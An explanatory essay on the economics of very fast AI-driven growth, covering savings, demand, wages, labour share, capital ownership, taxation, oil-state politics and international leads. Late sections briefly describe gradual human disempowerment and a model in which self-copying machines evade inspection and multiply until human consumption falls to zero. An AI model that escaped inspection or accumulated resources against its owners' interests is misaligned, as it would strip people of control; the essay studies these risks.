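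TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the chip market is growing only 11 percent in constant dollars and that higher prices account for most of the growth in sales. It attributes only part of the price increase to shortages. *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter from Capital Regime Intelligence, reports that ASML and TSMC have announced expansions, but also that data centres face growing difficulties with power and permits.

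Limits on chip production are a good reason to think the change-over could take longer than Binder's four years, especially if the first AI workers need a lot of computing, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth for decades. The Samsung engineer calls the forecast "ultimately a guess", and it covers only two to three years. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML expand from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

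### How much output people would choose to reinvest

Growth at the von Neumann rate leaves nothing for people to consume. To allow for consumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, for how fast an economy should grow if a society wants to get the most benefit from its consumption over time:

g = (λ − ρ) / θ

Here g is the resulting growth rate, and λ is the von Neumann rate, which is also the return on capital. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future because they are impatient or might not live to see it. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, they value an extra dollar half as much if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

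This formula matches Binder's results when ρ is 0.1 and θ is 1.5. The maximum rates below already include the effects of robots, costlier mining and energy, and construction lags.

| Plant use | Maximum growth rate per year | Growth rate with the savings rule | Doubling time with the savings rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.45 | 0.23 | 3.0 years |
| Full production | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
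| Emergency | 0.59 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Every hour | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

People in this calculation reinvest between half and three-fifths of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. In the shorter essay, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. A growth rate of half of 0.59 per year would give a doubling time of 28 months, so the essay's figure seems not to include some of the corrections.

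The rule is sensitive to both preferences. Most estimates of θ lie between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. At emergency hours, growth would be 0.49 if θ were 1 and 0.25 if it were 2. A discount rate of 10 percent is already high, but Binder points out that rapid growth driven by AI might bring political instability or a risk of human extinction. If people feared these outcomes enough to discount the future at 30 percent a year, growth would fall to 0.19. Binder doubts that any particular model of saving would be very reliable in such a world.

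Rivalry could increase saving. Ramsey's rule describes one planner deciding for an isolated society, but real countries compete for power and firms for markets. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first is about twice as large after two years and five times as large after four. The second country would have a strong reason to save more, even if its citizens would rather consume.

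This argument is strongest for states that expect to fight. It is weaker if a smaller country can protect itself by other means, such as nuclear weapons, or if rivals can agree on limits and verify compliance. For firms, reinvesting more helps only if the extra capacity is profitable, which depends on who buys the output.

### Whether growth needs human buyers

Firms today make things because someone, perhaps at the end of a long chain of suppliers, wants to buy them. If machines took most jobs, many people could no longer afford to buy them. *The Autofac Era* describes a future in which there are few jobs for people, but states pay everyone an income because the economic system would collapse without consumers.

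Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out when such a collapse could happen. He imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment owned by 10 other people. If machines take over only the fishing, workers move to the coconut groves and everyone can be better off. If machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts per day, so output falls to 200 items, even though the machines could produce 10,000.

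In the simplest version of Imas's model, spending determines output:

Y = C₀ / (1 − m)

C₀ is basic spending that doesn't depend on income, and m is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. When workers receive 60 percent of income, m is 0.62, and basic spending of 38 gives an output of 100. Suppose AI then lowers prices by 30 percent but cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent, which reduces m to 0.235. If people already have most of what they want, and cheaper goods therefore raise basic spending only to 40, output falls to 52. Basic spending would have to double to about 77 to keep output at 100.

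This version leaves out investment, which would make up most of Binder's economy. When Imas includes it, the owners' savings can in principle pay for new machines instead of going unspent. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Interest rates would normally fall until firms were willing to invest that much, but if they can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

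Binder's transition also needs investment above half of output, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone would want to invest that much. Imas considers it unrealistic unless there are many more profitable opportunities. Full automation would create them in Binder's model, because machines could earn back their cost within a few years by building more machines. But the return would be those machines, which are worth having only if the owners want them or can eventually use them to make something that somebody wants.

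Imas doubts that AI would shrink the economy. For that to happen, workers' share of income would have to fall almost to zero, owners would have to run out of new things to want, and governments would have to do nothing in response. But Imas expects weak demand to keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

Too little saving could also shrink an economy. Imas describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, so people save less. The capital stock gradually shrinks, and later generations are poorer even though technology keeps improving. In Imas's model, by contrast, owners save more than firms are willing to invest.

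Buyers other than workers could also absorb the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings, but most of those people could buy the goods only if they received some of the income from the machines. States could absorb far more. Two governments in an arms race might each want more factories because the other was building them, and a ruler could spend almost any amount on monuments or settlements in space. Firms that AI systems owned or controlled might reinvest all their profits even if no human wanted the result, which fits Korinek's point that machines can absorb resources as people do.

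Both sides' predictions depend on assumptions about ownership. Output collapses only if a small group owns nearly everything, wants little more for itself and sees no use for more machines. The state must also neither tax that group heavily nor invest itself. Growth near the maximum rate requires owners who value productive capacity for its own sake or fear falling behind a rival. If ordinary households owned most of the machines, they would probably spend much of the income, and growth would be closer to the rate Ramsey's rule gives. Lack of demand seems more likely to slow growth after several doublings than to prevent the first few, when power stations, housing and weapons could absorb much of the extra output.

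### What AI companies' investment implies

The best evidence of what investors expect from AI is how much they spend on it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) studies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which pay for most AI data centres. These companies' combined capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, or 2.4 percent of American GDP, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

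A firm that invests sensibly adds capital until the last server earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. If AI becomes m times as productive, the profitable amount of capital also becomes m times as large. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 implies an initial stock of $620 billion. The firms' investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. This has to cover one year's wear on the old stock, the expansion itself and three years' wear on the larger stock:

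2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

Solving this gives m = 2.7, so the firms' spending makes sense only if they believe AI has become at least 2.7 times as productive.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size. By 2030, AI would have added 5 percent to GDP with neither jump, 20 percent with one and 58 percent with both. Even two jumps would add an average of only 8.3 percent a year. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, not because of the investment data, so the data support the first jump much better than the later ones.

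The companies could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point out that telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. Wachter and Wachter still find an implied jump ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle when they treat each company as the sole survivor. The 2027 figures are uncertain too, because none of the companies has published formal guidance for that year.

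The model holds the rest of the economy fixed and contains no machines that build other machines, so it can't be used to test Binder's growth rates. By the formula at the start of this section, spending 2.4 percent of GDP a year on self-reproducing capital would produce a sector as large as today's economy in about seven years. But AI companies are buying chips and data centres, and making more of those still requires human workers and conventional factories.

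## Who would receive the income: wages, ownership and transfers

Most households now share in economic growth through their pay. If machines could do every job, income would go mainly to the people who owned the machines, and many households own almost nothing. Some economists therefore expect very fast growth to bring extreme inequality. Others reply that pay could still rise, or that a much richer economy could easily afford to support everyone.

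### The wage ceiling

An employer who can hire a machine for a job has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. The machine's owner has to earn interest on its price and cover its wear, so it costs per hour

price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) / hours worked per year

Binder's $30,000 robot works all 8,760 hours of the year. If it loses 15 percent of its value annually and the interest rate is 5 percent, its body costs about $0.68 an hour. In an economy growing near Binder's maximum rate, capital would earn about 60 percent a year, and the body would cost $2.57 an hour. Fast growth raises the ceiling on wages because the money tied up in a robot could earn more elsewhere.

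The robot also needs computing. On Binder's central estimate, a $425,000 server can do as much thinking as 30 people working around the clock. If the server loses 30 percent of its value a year, computing adds about $0.57 an hour to the robot's cost at the lower interest rate and $1.46 at the higher one. With computing included, the robot costs about $1.25 an hour at the lower rate or $4 at the higher one, before electricity and repairs, for work that Binder values at $30 an hour.

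The amount of computing needed is the least certain part. If human-level work takes ten times as much, the totals rise to about $6 and $17 an hour. If it takes a thousand times as much, the robot costs more than $500 an hour and most people keep their jobs. The ceiling also takes time to fall, because while robots are scarce, firms bid against each other for them and their rent stays close to the wages of the workers they replace.

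### Why the labour share would fall towards zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends the wage ceiling to a whole economy. His model assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, without which the economy could keep growing. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is of this kind, output becomes

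Y = A × (Q + H)

A worker earns A times the computing it would take to replicate their work, where A is the output from each unit of computing. Workers' share of income is therefore H/(Q + H), where Q is the amount of computing and H is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's work. This share tends to zero because Q keeps growing and H does not.

Labour's share of income could take years to fall close to zero. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips could support about 10 million human-level researchers in early 2026. Matching the world's 8 billion people would take 800 times as much computing, or about eight years at the recent pace of one doubling every ten months. Restrepo's formula would then put the labour share at a half. Another ten doublings would bring it down to 0.1 percent. If brains perform a thousand times as much computation as Trammell and Korinek assume,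 which is within Restrepo's range, both declines would come about eight years later.

The labour share of income can fall to nearly zero without pay falling. If output grew a thousandfold and pay stayed the same, the labour share would fall from 60 percent to 0.06 percent.

Restrepo doesn't expect pay to rise in supplementary jobs either. If a receptionist's wage rose above the cost of the computing that could replace her, the hotel would switch to a machine. He accepts that customers may value a human touch, but argues that enough computing could make up for it, for example by providing a superb AI therapist available at any hour. This argument is more persuasive for therapy than for sport or religious services, where people may care that a human is doing the work. If customers accept no substitute, the cost of computing doesn't cap wages, and the labour share could stay well above zero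 if customers spend much of their income on such services.

### Whether real wages would rise

The purchasing power of wages depends on prices as well as on the ceiling. Suppose labour makes up 60 percent of the cost of a typical product, and the cost of labour falls from $30 an hour to $4. If other costs stay the same, the product's price falls by 52 percent, so $4 buys what about $8 buys today. Workers are better off only if the prices of the things they buy fall faster than the cost of the machines that compete with workers.

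Restrepo nevertheless proves that, in his model, total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the wider economy has to pay them at least as much to stay. The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still lose. It assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, whereas people in a real AI-free zone would also need land and tools.

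Tools could become harder for workers to get. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with a robot sector that copies itself and another sector in which people work with equipment. When robots get better at copying themselves, owners move capital out of equipment and into robots. With the usual exponents of one-third for capital and two-thirds for labour, pay is proportional to

B / √A

where A is the number of robots one robot can build in a year and B measures how productive technology makes workers. If A quadruples, pay halves unless B doubles. A technology can therefore make the economy richer and still lower wages.

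Comparative advantage, by contrast, tends to raise wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, because they can trade with others who have different strengths. People could gain in a similar way from trading with robots that are ten times better than them at welding but only twice as good at childcare. Even so, wages could fall to zero, according to the essay. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with exactly the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once the capital stock has caught up. Those with different skills raise total wages, though people in competing jobs may lose.

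| How well machines replace workers | Wages if resources are plentiful | Wages if land or energy limits output |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Stagnate or grow slowly | Fall towards zero |
| Well, but imperfectly | Rise quickly | May rise or fall |

These are Trammell and Korinek's long-run results, which assume that new technology mostly improves machines. Restrepo finds that, during the transition, pay changes gradually if a shortage of computing holds automation back. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, pay can drop suddenly when software becomes able to do the last unautomated task in an occupation. Someone whose job is still hard to automate could meanwhile earn a large premium for a few years and then lose it.

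### Competition for land and energy

The economist Thomas Malthus argued that population would grow until food became scarce. In Korinek's accounting framework, machines absorb resources as people do, so a similar argument could apply to them. If machines keep multiplying, they will need more land and energy, and their owners might outbid people for both.

Suppose feeding one person takes 2,000 square metres of farmland, and a working robot uses 1,000 watts, including its computing. By Binder's figures, solar panels yield about 40 watts per square metre on average, so the same field could power 80 robots. A landlord who cared only about rent would lease it to the robots' owner unless food prices rose enough for a farmer to match the offer. Workers whose pay could not rise above the cost of a robot might then be unable to afford food, even in an economy producing more than ever.

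Trammell and Korinek's model includes a scarce resource. If technology improves only machines and resources take a fixed 5 percent of income, wages fall only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above 20, meaning that machines are almost perfect replacements for workers. If resources took half of all income, an elasticity above 2 would be enough. A Malthusian fall in wages therefore becomes more likely as land and energy grow scarce.

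They don't expect that soon, since sunlight delivers energy to the ground more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. But if energy use doubled every year along with the economy, it would grow 5,000-fold in about twelve years.

Restrepo adds that AI could expand the supply of energy and usable land. He shows that wages and land rents together would rise even if it did not. Landowners would gain from higher rents, so the danger is mainly to people who own only their labour.

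### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Most of these results describe a distant future, but Korinek and colleagues model the years to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They divide American workers into cognitive workers, who are exposed to AI, and all others, such as builders and electricians, who are not. Cognitive workers include managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff, and make up 62 percent of employment. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it cuts costs, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear. In the model, displaced workers have to search for other jobs, and wages in cognitive occupations adjust slowly.

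| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
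| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers' total income is therefore almost exactly what it would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.6), and owners of capital receive the whole gain. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but the median answers in their survey of American adults imply a scenario close to the substantial one.

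Pay depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. If the supply of capital responds to its return only a third as strongly as they assume, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9 percent lower than without AI, instead of 10 percent higher. If capital is available without limit at today's return, wages are 30 percent higher. This fits Trammell and Korinek's result, since workers in both models lose when the machines that replace them make capital expensive.

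Modest improvements from AI can be worse for workers than dramatic ones. If a firm replaces $100 of labour with $95 of AI, workers lose $100 of income and the economy gains $5. In one scenario with widespread automation, limited savings and scarce capital, compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario.

The model leaves out robotics, so the 34 percent rise in other wages might not last. In the model, electricians become scarce and well paid because nothing can replace them, but Binder expects that robots will be able to.

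The American labour share has already been falling. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. That doesn't put the economy most of the way to the extreme scenario, because the model starts from a conventional 60 percent and definitions of the labour share differ. It also doesn't show that AI is responsible. In 2025, Trammell and Korinek found only modest increases in capital's share, which other causes could easily explain. The speed of the decline would be a clearer sign of AI's effect. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, only slightly less than it fell in the four decades after 1980.

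### Who owns the machines

If wages stop being the main source of income, who gets rich will depend on who owns capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra machines were worth little without more workers to use them. When the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality in a way that full automation would end.

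Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. Suppose two families start with the same capital, and one reinvests 80 percent of its returns while the other reinvests 40 percent. After twenty years at a return of 5 percent, the thriftier family is 1.5 times as rich as the other. At 60 percent, it is about 120 times as rich. Inequality grows this much even though the less thrifty family also becomes about 120 times richer than it was.

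Many families have nothing to reinvest. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent hold no stocks. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded stock held by households, while the poorer half of the population owns 1 percent. About half of the latter group's wealth is property, usually their own homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Ordinary investors also have little access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen to 19 percent, from 8 percent in 2000.

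Poor countries would face the same problem. They have often grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and making better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers, which would leave countries' relative incomes roughly in proportion to their starting capital.

The argument about AI and inequality has several parts, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax (Albrecht, 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). A labour share near zero follows from almost any model of full automation, but ever-growing inequality also requires that some people keep saving more or earning more on their savings, and that nothing breaks up their fortunes.

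Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine that AI takes over everything while property law stays the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also points out that people found new work when farming stopped employing most of them. That is good evidence about machines that can do only some jobs, but weaker if they can do the new jobs too. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay doubts that today's rich would keep their lead, because he expects new forms of capital to appear faster than human investors can understand them, leaving AI systems as the owners of most capital. If so, owning shares now would offer less protection than the essay implies.

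### Whether a small tax would be enough

Optimists reply that a small share of a much larger economy would be plenty. Mechanize's *Life after work*, a post by a start-up that wants to automate all jobs, calls a tenfold increase in GDP a very conservative estimate of what full automation could bring. In an economy ten times as large, a tax of 5 percent of output would raise half of today's output. For the United States, with a GDP of $29 trillion in 2024 and about 340 million people, that is roughly $43,000 a year per person. A 6 percent tax would raise enough to replace all the wages Americans now earn.

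The arithmetic is right, but the tax revenue might come too late. An economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in a little over three years, but at the extreme scenario's growth rate this takes fifteen years. In that scenario, it would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP in 2030 to keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have had without AI. That is roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, and a 5 percent tax would cover little more than half of it. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

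What the economy produces also matters. In Binder's fastest transition, consumption stays at today's level while factories mostly make more machines. A transfer worth half of today's output would then equal more than 60 percent of household consumption. Either some factories would have to switch to consumer goods, or other people would have to consume less. Switching would slow growth only a little. If an economy with a capital-output ratio of 1.2 and 5 percent depreciation reinvested 45 percent of its output instead of 50 percent, it would double every 2.1 years instead of every 1.9.

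Tax revenue would not automatically grow tenfold, because most of it now depends on wages. Governments would have to tax capital, consumption or land instead. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark, who thinks growth as fast as the extreme scenario's would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". Governments could afford such options, but whether they would choose to share the money is a political question.

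Mechanize compares people after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who receive generous pensions while migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. The example shows that a population can live well on income it does not earn by working, but the migrants are not eligible for most of those benefits. People in countries with few machines could be excluded in the same way.

### Taxing capital that can move

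Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. They accept that it would slow growth, since growth would depend directly on saving. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave their heirs than about their own consumption, so such a tax should discourage saving less.

Fast growth would make it easier for investors to avoid a tax in a single country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines in place but puts all new investment into the other country. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a return of 5 percent, or eight months at 60 percent. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost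 anywhere, perhaps even to international waters.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But the revenue can't exceed what owners of land and other natural resources earn, which is at most about 5 percent of income. Trammell and Patel conclude that a resource tax could not contain inequality. It could still do a lot to prevent poverty. In an economy ten times as large, a tax that took half of that 5 percent would raise a quarter of today's output, or about $21,000 a year per American. If demand from machines raised the price of land and energy, the revenue would rise too.

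A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would also avoid penalising saving. In a note added later, Trammell and Patel say that such a tax would cause no inefficiency in a simple economy driven by capital. It would guarantee everyone an income but leave ownership of the machines as concentrated as before.

### Public funds and people who start with nothing

Governments could instead give people a stake before most of the growth happens. A public wealth fund buys shares and other assets and pays some of the income to citizens. Restrepo suggests that a country could similarly treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assesses policies on capital ownership as well as taxation.

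If the United States bought 5 percent of its $70 trillion capital stock, it would spend $3.5 trillion, about an eighth of a year's GDP, and each American would have a stake of roughly $10,000. At a return of 60 percent, that stake would earn $6,000 in the first year. If the fund paid out half its income and reinvested the rest, it would be earning about $27,000 per person after five years. At a return of 20 percent, it would be earning only about $3,300 per person by then. Even a small stake could replace much of a person's wage, but only if growth is close to Binder's maximum.

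The fund could not pay out much of its income and also keep its share of the economy's capital. If private owners reinvested 80 percent of their income while the fund reinvested half, its share would fall from 5 percent to about 2 percent in five years. Its payments would still grow, but more slowly than private wealth. A fund that held mostly houses and listed companies could also miss much of the growth if that growth came from unlisted AI firms.

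An American fund would do nothing for people in countries that own little capital. If the world economy grew tenfold, a worldwide income tax of 5 percent could pay every person half of today's average world income, far more than most people in the poorest countries live on now. But no institution can collect such a tax, and Trammell and Patel call redistribution between countries an even more utopian hope than a global capital tax.

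## Whether states would still depend on their citizens

Governments today need people to pay taxes, make goods and fight wars. Binder argues that this need has supported political accountability, because rulers must keep the cooperation of the people they depend on. An automated state could get its revenue from factories and its security from the weapons they produce. Binder compares citizens to horses, which worked fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", a country whose rulers live on oil money and can ignore their people.

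The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the same reasoning to public spending. Schools and hospitals now pay for themselves partly through the taxes of the people they educate and treat. A government that earned its money from AI would get no such return, so it would have less financial reason to provide schools and hospitals.

Military need may also have mattered. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, retells a common account in which popular government declined once highly trained armoured horsemen dominated war, because autocracies could supply them more easily.

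But a state's need for its people has never guaranteed them a say. The Soviet Union relied on millions of workers and conscripts and remained a dictatorship. Democracies also pay pensions to people who no longer work or serve in the military, partly because pensioners vote. The need for people probably matters most when elections and courts fail, since workers can still strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Full automation would remove both of these checks, even if elections continued.

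### What oil money has done to politics

Oil states are the closest test of Binder's argument, and political scientists have long disagreed about them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and allowed for lasting differences between countries. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to keep autocracies from becoming democracies. They judged that only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

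Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold. They also point out that measuring the effect of resources requires comparing the 53 countries with a group of others. Many of the 53 became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

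Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, which gave rulers money to cut taxes and reward supporters. If this is right, oil did little political harm until the state controlled the income.

Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and considers the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer to be robust, though he had already taken a side in the debate. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but they too find substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

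This research may overstate or understate the harm oil does. Poliscidata's *Correcting the Resource Curse* describes a study that attributes some of the apparent effect to survivorship bias. For example, if oil helped small monarchies stay independent while larger states absorbed their neighbours without oil, the surviving countries would make oil look more favourable to autocracy than it was. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* finds that countries with better institutions are more likely to produce oil in the first place, which can hide some of the damage it does.

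The effect of new oil discoveries also varies a great deal between countries, according to Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy*. A huge find in Guyana has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, according to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Norway and Botswana as countries that have managed their resources well.

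The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Binder's. Oil money seems to help autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

### How far automation resembles oil

Automation could weaken citizens' influence over the state more than oil has. Even the richest oil state still needs people to run its ministries, police its streets and repair its pipelines, although it can hire many of them abroad. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but this is only partly reassuring, because it still taxes a large working population and every democracy so far has needed its citizens' work.

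The money from AI might not go to the state. Private companies own most AI systems today, much as foreign companies once controlled most oil. A government funded by taxes on a few very large companies would depend on their owners, who might become more powerful than voters or the government.

Spreading ownership more widely, through the funds or transfers that economists have proposed, would give citizens an income but not necessarily leverage over their government. A nurse who objects to a government can stop working, and it can't confiscate her skills, whereas it could seize a shareholder's machines and keep them running. Citizens who lived on dividends would depend on courts and elections to protect their property, and Binder expects those institutions to weaken.

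### What a two-year lead would be worth

Automation could also change the balance of power between countries. Binder argues that a small country with automated industry could outproduce a much more populous one without it, and that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output. If two countries start at the same size and the second stands still until it automates, the leader's advantage is

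e^(gL)

where g is the continuous growth rate and L is the lead in years. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same.

| Growth rate per year | Advantage from a six-month lead | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (about today's rate) | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 0.32 (Binder's estimate with ordinary saving) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.59 (the same economy reinvesting everything) | 1.3 | 3.3 |
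| 0.69 (doubling every year) | 1.4 | 4 |

Even the full fourfold advantage would take years to appear, because industry has to change over first. Binder estimates that after six years the leader would have four times its original electricity supply and a country two years behind would have twice, so the leader's advantage would be only twofold.

Growth rates might also differ. Among the rich countries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Germany has the slowest estimated growth and France the fastest. Taken literally, the estimates imply that if the two economies were the same size and Germany automated two years earlier, France would overtake it less than three years after starting. Differences in saving could matter just as much. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian countries could lose the race to build advanced AI but still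 win the industrial race. A government that forced its economy to reinvest everything, and grew at 0.59 as a result, would overtake an equally large rival growing at 0.32 about two and a half years after starting, even if it started two years later.

The size of a country's existing industry matters too. A country with a sixteenth of its rival's industry would need a four-year lead to draw level, even if its industry doubled every year. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors.

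Imitation would shrink the lead. A country that bought or copied its rival's robots might fall only six months behind, leaving the leader with 1.4 times as much output. An earlier essay, Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicted that growth in the tens of percent would put the leading countries' GDP far ahead within a decade. At 30 percent growth, a country would become about eleven times as large in that time as an initially equal rival that kept growing at 2 percent. But if the rival reached 30 percent two years after the leader did, the leader's economy would remain only about 1.6 times as large.

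Binder's growth model also leaves out foreign trade, so it assumes the leader can make everything it needs. A real leader might depend on other countries for copper or for the machines that print advanced chips, and those countries could refuse to sell. *Trajectories to 2036*, another forum post, stresses access to raw materials, territory and industrial production. It also gives a substantial chance that one side would take radical action, possibly military, to stop the other from developing human-level AI. A two-year lead would be worth little if it led the other side to attack the leader's factories in the first year.

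### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern beyond governments to the economy and culture. People influence all three openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also by taking part, because companies need staff and governments need officials. Replacing people with AI could weaken both kinds of influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

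Each step toward replacing people with AI could look sensible. A company might automate because its competitors have lower costs, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better and arrive sooner. As wages shrank, companies would pay more attention to buyers other than workers, and the owners of automated firms would have more money to lobby for laws that make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such changes would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

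This argument about incentives provides no reliable estimate of how likely the outcome is or how long it would take. Voters could act while they still had influence, for example by requiring human control of companies and public offices, but a country with such rules might lose ground to one without them.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an extreme version, modeled by the economists Ely and Szentes. Machines in this model can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some copy themselves too readily, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from the others. These multiply until the whole economy consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Binder's maximum-growth economy also leaves nothing for consumption, but there a planner chooses this, while in Ely and Szentes's model a market failure causes it. Real owners would have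 a strong reason to inspect machines that never produced anything they could use, so the result depends heavily on inspection continuing to fail.

Citizens would lose the power to withhold their labour even if machines took over all work gradually, during a century of 3 percent annual growth. They would have more time to respond than under fast growth, but a slow loss of influence might also be harder to notice.

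### What speed adds

Other harms would come from the pace of change, even if many people kept their jobs. In an economy that doubled every year, output would grow sixteenfold during a four-year presidential term. A law that took two years to pass would apply to an economy four times as large as the one lawmakers had studied.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining the past century's discoveries happening in ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

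If everything sped up equally, events would just happen sooner, but people can't think ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed timetables. A US advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because regulators had to announce it at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help with many decisions, though people would still have to understand and approve the most important ones.

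They therefore want governments to prepare before rapid growth begins. One proposal is to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep the best AI available to many parties. They also recommend an early agreement on how to share power, because a country that doesn't know whether it will lead has much more reason to accept limits on the leader than one that is already ahead.

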